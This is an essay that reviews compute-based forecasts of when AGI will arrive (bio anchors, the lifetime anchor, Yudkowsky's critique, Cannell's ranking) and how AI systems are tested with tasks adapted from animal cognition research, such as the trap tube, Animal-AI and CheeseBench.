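In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes applies his idea of an undiscovered learning algorithm to the lifetime anchor. He doesn't fully commit to the idea, but if it is right, Cotra's main reasons for doubting the anchor no longer count against it. The algorithm being unknown would explain why companies hadn't trained such a system, and the way current networks scale would be weak evidence about a different kind of learner.

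He also thinks that multiplying by 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer would need. On chips that perform 5 × 10⁹ operations per joule, it takes

10¹⁵ ÷ (5 × 10⁹) = 200,000 watts

This is already 10,000 times what a brain uses. Multiplying it by another 1,000, on the grounds that machines are generally worse than nature, would raise it to 200 megawatts, which Byrnes thinks makes no sense. His point about energy is sound, but it doesn't address how much data a machine would need. A computer could match the brain operation for operation and still need 1,000 times as much experience, unless its algorithm learned as efficiently as a person does. Byrnes assumes it would, because engineers will have found the brain's method.

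His best guess is that the factor should be well below 1, for the same reason he thinks simulating neurons is wasteful. For example, a programmer could replace a loop of perhaps 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm with one line of code for a sine wave.

Byrnes considers it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that once someone understands the algorithm, training a transformative system would cost under $10 million and be less than ten years away. He allows three to six years for building good software and chips, since seven years passed between AlexNet and the billion-weight language model GPT-2. Training could be fairly quick. AlphaStar's took 14 days, so ten times as much computation would take 140 days on the same machines, and the system would process about 80 seconds of experience every second.

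That speed requires work that can be divided among many chips and experience that a computer can speed up, such as videos, books and virtual worlds. A robot that had to learn by handling real objects could learn only at the pace of the real world, although several robots might be able to share what they learned. Byrnes thinks it very unlikely that AI would have to learn this way, but Sutton, who distrusts simulated worlds, might disagree.

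### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects the whole method. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) compares it to arguing that because a brain runs on 20 watts, AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That argument is obviously absurd because we know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing them on computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AGI uses it.

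He says the arrival date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge. The first is easy to plot on a graph, the second is much harder to measure, and we know almost nothing about the third. Biology supplies one example of the third, because evolution produced human intelligence without any knowledge of how to build minds.

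Moravec estimated the brain's speed at about 10¹³ operations a second. Supercomputers passed that speed by 2002, but nobody knew what program to run on them. Yudkowsky adds that if enough computation made the program easy to find, the computers of 1988 should already have matched the agility and vision of spiders.

He is nonetheless confident that someone who knew enough could build a mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain does. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain has to recognise a face in about 100 steps, with an enormous number of cells working in parallel to compensate. A chip can perform billions of steps one after another, and some calculations that take a huge number of parallel operations need far fewer when done in sequence.

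His objection is therefore stronger against using a biological figure as the most likely requirement than against using it as an upper limit. Cotra partly intended her estimate as an upper limit, reasoning that by the time people can afford one expensive method, somebody may already have used a cheaper one. Yudkowsky answered that even a limit is worthless if the expensive method would not work. He suspected that a GPT-style network, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

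### How the forecasts have fared

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that Cotra got most of the hard parts right but that her date now looks about twenty years too late. She predicted the boom in data centres quite accurately. Her main mistake was about algorithms. She expected better methods to make computation about 30% more productive each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. With some smaller errors in the same direction, total progress came to a factor of 10.7 a year where her approach predicted 3.6. After five years, the difference amounts to

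(10.7 ÷ 3.6)⁵ ≈ 230

Cotra said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the best image classifier of 2019 could match AlexNet with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. She thought progress on a transformative system would be slower and assumed a halving time of two to three years. But later research suggested that methods improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. When the forecaster John Crox put the real growth rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

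The choice of anchor affected the forecast less than one might expect from the argument about it. If progress continued at 10.7-fold a year, a 1,000-fold error in the estimate of the computation AGI needs would change the date by only about three years. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that can plan over hours or days, barely changes the model's results.

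*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives Yudkowsky more credit. It argues that averaging several guesses helps only if the method that produced them was sound. It also argues that much recent progress came from letting models reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra hadn't modelled. Some evidence supports the second claim. Epoch AI finds that leading scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. GPT-5 also used less training computation than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5.

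Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on the date, since he expected AGI well before 2050. He was less accurate about how it would happen, because he expected a new approach to replace the one she was measuring, and progress has instead come mostly from bigger neural networks and better training methods. His suspicion about GPT-style networks is hard to test exactly because developers have added so much reinforcement learning, but the models built on them have gone far beyond GPT-3.

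### Ranking minds by their training

Jacob Cannell proposed in 2022 that training computation explains most of the differences in intelligence among both animals and machines. He calls it "cumulative optimization power" and calculates it as

P = C × T

where C is the amount of computation in each cycle and T the number of cycles over a lifetime or a training run. His estimates put brains and programs on one scale:

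| Learner | Lifetime or training computation (operations) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |

Cannell thinks the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, only larger and trained for longer. Language also let people learn what their ancestors had found out. He predicted from the growth in training runs that machines would become as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. The forecast looks good so far.

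The ranking is less convincing as a theory. AlphaGo ranks between a lizard and a cat, but it plays Go better than any person and can't do anything else. Cannell limits the rule to flexible, efficient systems, which makes it hard to refute, since anyone can call a counterexample inefficient. His list includes the computers that secured the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10²⁸ operations and learned nothing. Grok 4 used about 50 times as much training computation as his figure for a person, yet a person can learn a new job in ways that a model with fixed weights can't. Training computation seems to limit what a system can learn without determining what it learns.

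Cannell and Byrnes draw opposite conclusions from the brain. Byrnes thinks the world has plenty of hardware but lacks the right algorithm. Cannell thinks ideas are easy to come up with and that progress depends on computers big enough to test them.

### The cheap education of an engineer

Brains and language models differ enormously in how much computation they use for learning compared with working. A brain uses about the same amount per year for either, so raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work.

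Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, put the ratio for a future human-level AI at several hundred million, based on how language models scale. A system that took 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, for example, would have a ratio of

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

Existing models are somewhere between the two. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, and running takes about two. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a copy that produced ten tokens a second all year would produce about 320 million. The number of weights cancels out, which leaves

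(6 × 15 trillion) ÷ (2 × 320 million) ≈ 140,000

The ratio matters because a company that has trained a system can use the same computers to run it. If training took a year, those computers would then be able to run 20 artificial engineers for a year at a ratio of 20 to 1, or 300 million at a ratio of 300 million to 1, which is more than the workforce of most countries.

Carl Shulman's explanation is that human brains are badly undertrained for their size because people die too soon. Hoffmann and colleagues' work on language models implies that a network trained with a fixed amount of computation does best with about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which would take a person about 20 million years at three words a second without sleep. Evolution couldn't produce people who learned for that long, because accidents and disease would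 have killed them first.

Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation. He believes the brain holds far less information than its synapse count suggests. But even at his later estimate of 100 gigabytes, the same rule implies about 100,000 years of study if a weight stores about 2 bits. His other objections are stronger. People often stop improving at a skill after a few years of practice, which is odd if they need millions of years. The rule also comes from one kind of neural network, and he doubts the cortex follows it.

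Some of the gap comes from economics. A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of copies of a model, so it is worth training the model far longer than any one user would need. An engineer's learning can't be copied, so the cost of raising an engineer can't be spread this way. The figure of 20 also leaves out what the engineer inherited. Adding the evolution anchor would raise it to about 3 × 10¹⁸, though all living animals share the benefit of that computation.

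### Separating hardware from ideas

The most direct test would be to run modern methods on old computers, or old methods on modern computers. Yudkowsky suggested two tests of old methods. If algorithms improve as steadily as Cotra assumed, researchers should be able to match GPT-2 using methods from before 2017 and about twice the computation, and AlphaGo using methods from 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation. He meant these as thought experiments and clearly expected them to fail.

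In 2022 Karpathy tried the first kind of test on a small scale by rebuilding LeCun's 1989 digit reader, which had originally taken three days to train. He then added modern techniques that cut its errors by 60% without using more data or making the network slower to run. Training took about four times as long, so LeCun's team could have done the same in roughly 12 days if they had known the techniques. To improve it much further, Karpathy needed more data and a larger network.

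In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that the modern program Stockfish could play at the same level on an ordinary PC from 1994. By that estimate, desktop computers were fast enough for champion-level chess before anyone knew how to write the software. But Hippke also found that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than traditional programs do, so the same may not be true of systems that learn.

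Another test is whether better methods help equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that testing individual techniques on small models explained only a small part of the estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They attributed most of the improvement to replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, so a researcher who had invented it in 1995 would have seen little benefit and might well have dropped it.

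This is the best evidence that present methods needed something like present hardware. It doesn't settle whether a brain-like method would need it too, since such a method might have been good from the start, as Byrnes supposes. His view would become far more likely if someone found a learning method that gave a small network on an old computer much more of a child's ability to learn, and Cannell's would if every new method helped only in very large systems.

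#### What falling prices show

AI is also becoming much cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

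Cheaper chips explain only a little of this. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI falls six times as fast as the price of computation. If that compares rates of exponential decline, computation gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, since

13^(1/6) ≈ 1.5

The remaining factor of 8 or 9 must come from elsewhere, such as smaller models, better methods and competition. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices fell more slowly overall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by a factor of 75 a year, but the decline slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. Part of the early drop may come from companies lowering the high prices they could charge before they had competitors.

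The first system to do something therefore tends to use far more hardware than the task needs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. But this comparison covers only the hardware needed to run a model. A model that runs on less hardware may have taken as much computation to train as the one it replaced, and its developer may have trained it on the older model's answers.

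### Running, training and discovering

Whether human-level learning needs today's hardware depends on whether the question is about running a system, training it or discovering how to train it, because these can take very different amounts of computation. In 2024 the company Exo Labs ran a language model with 15 million weights on a PC with a Pentium II, a processor from the 1990s. The model wrote simple children's stories at about one token a second. But it had learned from stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, and researchers had spent decades finding the methods behind all three models.

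Running a human-level AI probably takes less hardware than training one. Byrnes's estimate that a gaming computer would be enough may be too optimistic, especially about memory, but a large data centre could supply even the higher estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain. The hardware needed for training is more uncertain. If the lifetime anchor is right, training would take 10²⁴ FLOP. A card with the speed of an RTX 4090 would need almost 400 years for that, but 1,000 such cards would need about five months if they could share the work. If Karnofsky's ratio is right, only the richest companies or governments could train one.

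The computation needed to discover a learning method is the hardest to estimate, because it includes all the experiments that fail. Byrnes expects one or two full-length training runs and many smaller studies to be enough. Neural network companies spend enormous amounts on computation, much of it for research. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes serving customers. AI models now design and run some of the experiments, and running those models takes additional computation. Discovering a learning method could therefore require the data centres of 2026, even if the method would have worked on the computers of 2005.

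The answer matters for laws such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A system that learned as efficiently as the lifetime anchor implies could reach human level with a tenth of that compute. If its developers needed only a roomful of gaming graphics cards to train it, regulators might not notice it.

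## Testing machines with tasks designed for animals

Researchers have to test a finished machine to find out what it can do, because estimates of computation can't show this. For more than a century, comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, have tested learners that can't answer questions. Researchers have adapted some of their tasks for reinforcement-learning programs and language models.

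In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans usually failed when his questioner didn't know the answer. The horse was watching for tiny movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number. The case helped teach psychologists that an animal can pass a test without having the ability being tested. Good experiments therefore include controls, which are extra versions of the task that a simpler trick wouldn't solve.

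### The trap tube

Experimenters use the trap-tube test to find out whether an animal understands that unsupported things fall. They put food in a clear horizontal tube with a pit in the middle. The animal can push the food with a stick from either end. The food slides out if the animal pushes from one end, but drops into the pit if it pushes from the other. The experimenter puts the food to the left or right of the pit at random, so an animal that guesses will succeed about half the time.

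Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave this task to four capuchin monkeys in 1994, and one of them learned to get the food reliably. She might have understood what the pit did, or she might have learned to put the stick in the end farther from the food, which always works. To find out, the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the pit was above the food and harmless, and either end would work. The monkey kept using the far end, which suggested that she was following a rule about distance.

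But adult humans often avoid the harmless pit too, as Francisco Silva and colleagues reported in 2005. Although people know that food doesn't fall upwards, avoiding the pit has no downside, so they have little reason to drop a habit that works.

In 2006 Amanda Seed and colleagues gave rooks a tube with two pits, only one of which would trap the food, so a bird that avoided the wrong pit lost its meal. Seven of eight birds learned which way to move the food. They might have memorised what the dangerous pit looked like, so Seed's team switched to tubes where its appearance no longer helped. Only one of the seven passed these later tests, and without them it would have looked no more capable than the other six.

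### The Animal-AI testbed

Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory where a program or a person can take tests like those given to animals. The player is a ball in a walled arena 40 times as wide as itself. Green and yellow balls are food, red ones are harmful, and the player loses points over time. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, compare this loss of points to withholding food from laboratory animals so that they are keen to find it.

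The designers held a competition in 2019 with 300 tasks, each in three versions. Almost all the tasks were adapted from animal experiments. Developers could train their programs in the arena with its objects, but they didn't see the tasks. More than 60 programs entered, most of them based on reinforcement learning. The winner's developers had rewarded it for gaining height, so it sought out ramps.

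In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tasks. The children earned an average of 61% of the available points, and the programs 34%. The last column below gives the chance that a program picked at random outscored a child picked at random, with ties counting as half, so 50% would mean the groups did equally well.

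| Level | What the player has to do | Program beats child |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several visible foods | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Find a way around walls or through tunnels | 3% |
| 4. Avoidance | Reach food without touching dangerous ground | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Work out where food must be because it isn't elsewhere | 13% |
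| 6. Generalisation | Repeat earlier tasks in new colours | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has rolled out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number of foods | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use blocks as tools to get food | 25% |

The programs came close to the children on the first two levels. They did badly on the last level, and look fairly good there only because most children did badly too.

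Level 6 tests whether programs rely on shortcuts by changing the colour of the walls and floor. This shouldn't matter to a program that has learned how to reach food, but it made a large difference to the programs' scores. The winner also got around a Y-shaped fence to reach food inside it, but failed when the positions were reversed, so its success on the first version doesn't show that it could plan a detour.

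The two best programs, however, solved mazes with four and six arms, where the average child was on the borderline between passing and failing. The children also had twice as long as the programs for each task, to allow for slower reactions. Their scores were related to how often they played joystick games, but not clearly to age, so the test partly measured practice with video games.

Training on the test tasks wasn't enough to fix the programs' problems. The later journal version of *The Animal-AI Environment* describes Dreamer-v3, a more advanced program that was trained on the testbed's tasks for 25 million steps. It would have come 25th in the competition, two places above a program with a few handwritten rules for heading towards food.

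### One failure and two conclusions

Language models did even worse when first tested. Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models completed some of the easiest tasks, but children did better at every level. Showing the models a worked example made no consistent difference.

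The models had to steer by writing short scripts, such as "turn 90 degrees, then go forward 10 units", and got one new picture after each script finished. A model that turned around could miss food beside it because it saw nothing during the turn. Each model could also use no more than 30 scripts per task, a limit set to save money, whereas a child could adjust course continuously.

Suppose some food rolls out of sight behind a wall. To reach it, the model has to turn 65° to the right and travel 30 units to a gap two units wide. It writes the correct script, but the software rounds turns down to a multiple of 6°, so it turns only 60°. By the time it reaches the wall, it is off course by

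30 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 units

It misses the gap, spends its remaining scripts trying to line itself up, and runs out.

A model may score zero because it doesn't understand that food still exists when it is out of sight, or because it can't steer to food it has located. The experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the task with a transparent wall. If the model still misses the food, steering is probably to blame. If it reaches the food only when the food is visible, memory is a better explanation. The model's written reasoning could also help, for example if it mentioned that the food was behind the wall.

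The three models already struggled at level 3, where they had to get around obstacles, so their failures at level 8 are weak evidence about whether they could keep track of hidden food. The models are also two years old, and much stronger ones have come out since.

### Stricter standards for machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes what a system can do from what it does in a particular test. A machine can fail because it lacks an ability or because something about the test keeps it from using that ability. One remedy is to give humans and machines the same limits.

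In 2019, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou tested people on patterns that look meaningless to humans but that an image classifier confidently labels as, say, a penguin. The classifier has to choose a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can usually just say that the pattern is nonsense. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels too, people picked the machine's answer more often than chance would predict, so some of the apparent difference between human and machine vision came from the rules of the test.

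The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that people also hold machines to stricter standards than themselves. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he calls this bias "anthropofabulation", or scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. He points out that critics of AI seldom examine the human performance they use for comparison as closely as they examine the machines' performance.

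Voudouris and colleagues report that children don't reliably bend a wire into a hook without help until they are 8 to 10, although the task, which Betty the crow managed, seems simple to adults. Testing children on Animal-AI was partly a way to avoid such inflated expectations. At least six children solved each task, so every task was possible, but the average child scored below the average pass mark.

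Adults make basic mistakes too. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about where things in a scene are after something moves. People were right 84% of the time when the movement didn't change the answer, but only 68.5% when it did. On one kind of question about depth, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. If a model made the same errors, a critic might well say it had no understanding of how objects move.

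Buckner's complaint is a good reason to distrust any test for which nobody has measured how people or animals do. But it doesn't excuse every failure. Children actually took the Animal-AI tests, and they easily beat the programs.

### Rodent tasks as text

More recent models have done better than rodents on a text version of some laboratory tasks, although this comparison favours the machines in several ways. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine standard tasks for mice and rats into maps made of keyboard characters. A model sees the map, chooses a few moves and receives a reward or penalty, without being told the goal. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 86.7%, compared with a reference figure of 78.9% for rodents and 38% for random moves.

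Opus 4.7 got its best result in the radial arm maze, where a rat has to collect food from four of eight arms without returning to one it has already visited. The model succeeded every time, compared with about 70% for rodents and 10% for the best of six smaller open-weight models. Its success shows that a language model can remember where it has been.

But Opus 4.7's overall lead over the rodents is doubtful, because Bugaud tested each model with three views of every task and counted only the best result. With ten attempts per view, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score about 63% on average because of luck. Bugaud estimates that using only the standard view from above would lower scores by 5 to 15 percentage points. Opus 4.7 would then score between 72% and 82%, which could be above or below the rodents' score.

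The rodent figures aren't exact either, because no rodent took these tests. Bugaud estimated success rates from published experiments that used other measures, such as how far a mouse swam. For a task in which rats avoid a shock by crossing to the other side of a box, the 70% figure comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, while rats that hadn't exercised reached about 53%. Most of the leading models scored only 10% to 40% on this task, and a simple learning program scored 100%.

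Some tasks also changed when they were converted to text. In the Morris water maze, a mouse swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface, then has to remember where the platform was. In the text version, a symbol on the map marks the platform, so a program can succeed every time by going straight to the symbol, without remembering anything.

The result shows that a language model can discover what a task requires from rewards alone, but its success depends heavily on the setup. One of the smaller models scored from 20% to 57%, depending on settings such as how much history it could see and how many moves it made at once.

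### Leaked tasks and different bodies

Models have also been trained on descriptions of these experiments, so a model that recognises a radial arm maze could recall what rats are supposed to do there. CheeseBench begins by telling a model that it is in a behavioural experiment and should get as much reward as possible, a hint that a mouse doesn't get.

Specific test items can also leak into training data. The Animal-AI tasks were secret during the competition, but the designers published them afterwards. Mecattaf and colleagues warn that once a fixed set of test questions is public, developers may train new models on it, intentionally or not.

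Sometimes the training is deliberate. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) released a 300-question test of whether programs that generate video keep track of objects that go out of sight, along with 1.5 million training examples. A model they trained on these examples became the best of its type. A high score on the test therefore no longer shows that a model worked out object permanence from watching the world, as a baby might, although such training is a sensible way to improve a video model.

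Differences in the senses available can favor either the machine or the animal. A model with a map sees a whole maze at once, which a mouse can't do, but a mouse can smell food and feel the walls with its whiskers. Changing a task's format can also change which ability it tests. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) points out that psychologists usually test children's understanding of other people's beliefs with picture books, while most such tests of language models use only text.

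A more realistic body doesn't necessarily make a test fairer. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) replaces the rolling ball with an agent that has limbs. This is closer to a real animal, but a program could fail a memory test because it falls over on its way to the food, even if it remembers where the food is.

### The embodied Turing test

Some researchers think that controlling a body should be part of the test. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022; journal version 2023), by Zador, LeCun and many others, proposed an "embodied Turing test". Turing's original test was whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. In the new version, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the living one. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, or an artificial squirrel might have to jump from tree to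 tree.

To pass at the level of a mouse, a machine would have to do much more than solve a maze. It would have to run over rough ground, climb, groom itself and handle seeds with its paws. It would also have to explore a strange place in the dark, learn the way to water within a few visits and run for shelter when a hawk-like shape passed overhead. An artificial oldfield mouse would also have to dig a burrow with an escape tunnel. The hardest requirement might be doing all this with one system that decides for itself when to eat, dig or flee, and still copes with a sore foot.

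Separate programs can already do some of these things. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a neural network to move a realistic simulated rat by copying the recorded movements of real rats. The simulated rat could walk, rear up and groom. But the recordings determined what it did next, so it never had to choose between finishing a meal and running away.

The neuroscientist Bing Brunton makes a stronger case for bodies in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026). She argues that the only systems everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, so bodies may be necessary for intelligence. This argument is weak, because all of those systems are also made of living cells, and few AI researchers think a machine would need those. She also points out that a well-built body simplifies the brain's work, which is a good reason to study bodies. A springy leg, for example, absorbs a bump without any instructions.

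The embodied Turing test avoids some of the problems with CheeseBench, since a program can't pass by recognising a famous experiment. But it tests so many abilities at once that failures are hard to interpret. If the artificial mouse starves, the cause could be poor memory, weak paws or a bad sense of smell. An engineer would still need something like the trap tube and its controls to find the cause.

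### Basic abilities at the end of 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, tests whether models can do easy things every time. It has 544 questions that most people find simple, covering 20 basic abilities. In one example, from Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

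The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average fell to 86%. A drop of that size doesn't require any deep confusion. If a model has a 97% chance of being right each time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting five in a row right is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

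People also slip now and then, so a fair comparison would require them to answer the same questions repeatedly.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This fits Moravec's paradox, as do the results of an earlier test. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% on simple visual puzzles, compared with 94.1% for adults.

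However, Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it is good for finding weaknesses but can't show how common they are in ordinary use. The 73% figure also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures. And many of the questions test abilities that people don't share with animals, such as finding the third letter of a word, rather than shared ones such as telling green from yellow, which pigeons can do.

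*FlowBench* also shows that machine vision isn't uniformly worse than human vision. On questions about whether things counted as close, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%. The exact gap is uncertain because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. Squirrels judge distance before every jump, and a language model now seems to do it better than people, at least in pictures.

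Tests of basic visual abilities are useful for measuring reliability, but they are a poor measure of how far a model is from human intelligence overall. A household robot that made 1,000 visual judgements an hour and got 97% of them right would make 30 mistakes an hour. Its owner would want to know about those mistakes even if the robot were very good at mathematics. Tests that use still pictures also leave out action, so a model can correctly judge that a branch is within reach without being able to land on it.

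### What a fair test would need

A fair test would match the learners' prior experience, as Lalit Pandey and colleagues did when they trained networks on recordings of what newborn chicks would see. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because animals can't read the text it is trained on. Experimenters could at least report what each learner had already encountered, including any similar tasks, and how they counted its experience.

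The tasks should be new to everyone taking the test. Animal-AI makes it easy to generate thousands of variations, but changing colours and starting positions is not enough. Seed's rooks faced tubes that looked different but required the same understanding, and designers of machine tests could do something similar. They would also need to keep some tasks secret and replace them after use. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games, which shows that a test doesn't have to include familiar animal experiments.

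Learning curves are more informative than final scores. Suppose a mouse starts at 50% on a choice between two doors and reaches 80% after 20 trials, while a model scores 80% throughout. Both finish at 80%, but only the mouse has learned during the test. The model may have known the answer already, or it may be unable to improve. Learning curves would be especially useful in CheeseBench, because its rodent figures come from animals at the end of their training, while the models' averages include their first attempts.

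The designers also need to say what the test is for, since that determines which failures matter. A researcher who wants to copy how animals learn should check whether the program makes the same mistakes as the animal, because two learners can get the same score in different ways. If the test is for whether a program keeps track of things it can't see, the designers should make steering as easy as possible. But someone buying a robot to fetch their glasses from behind the sofa needs it to remember and to steer, and can reasonably count a failure at either against it.
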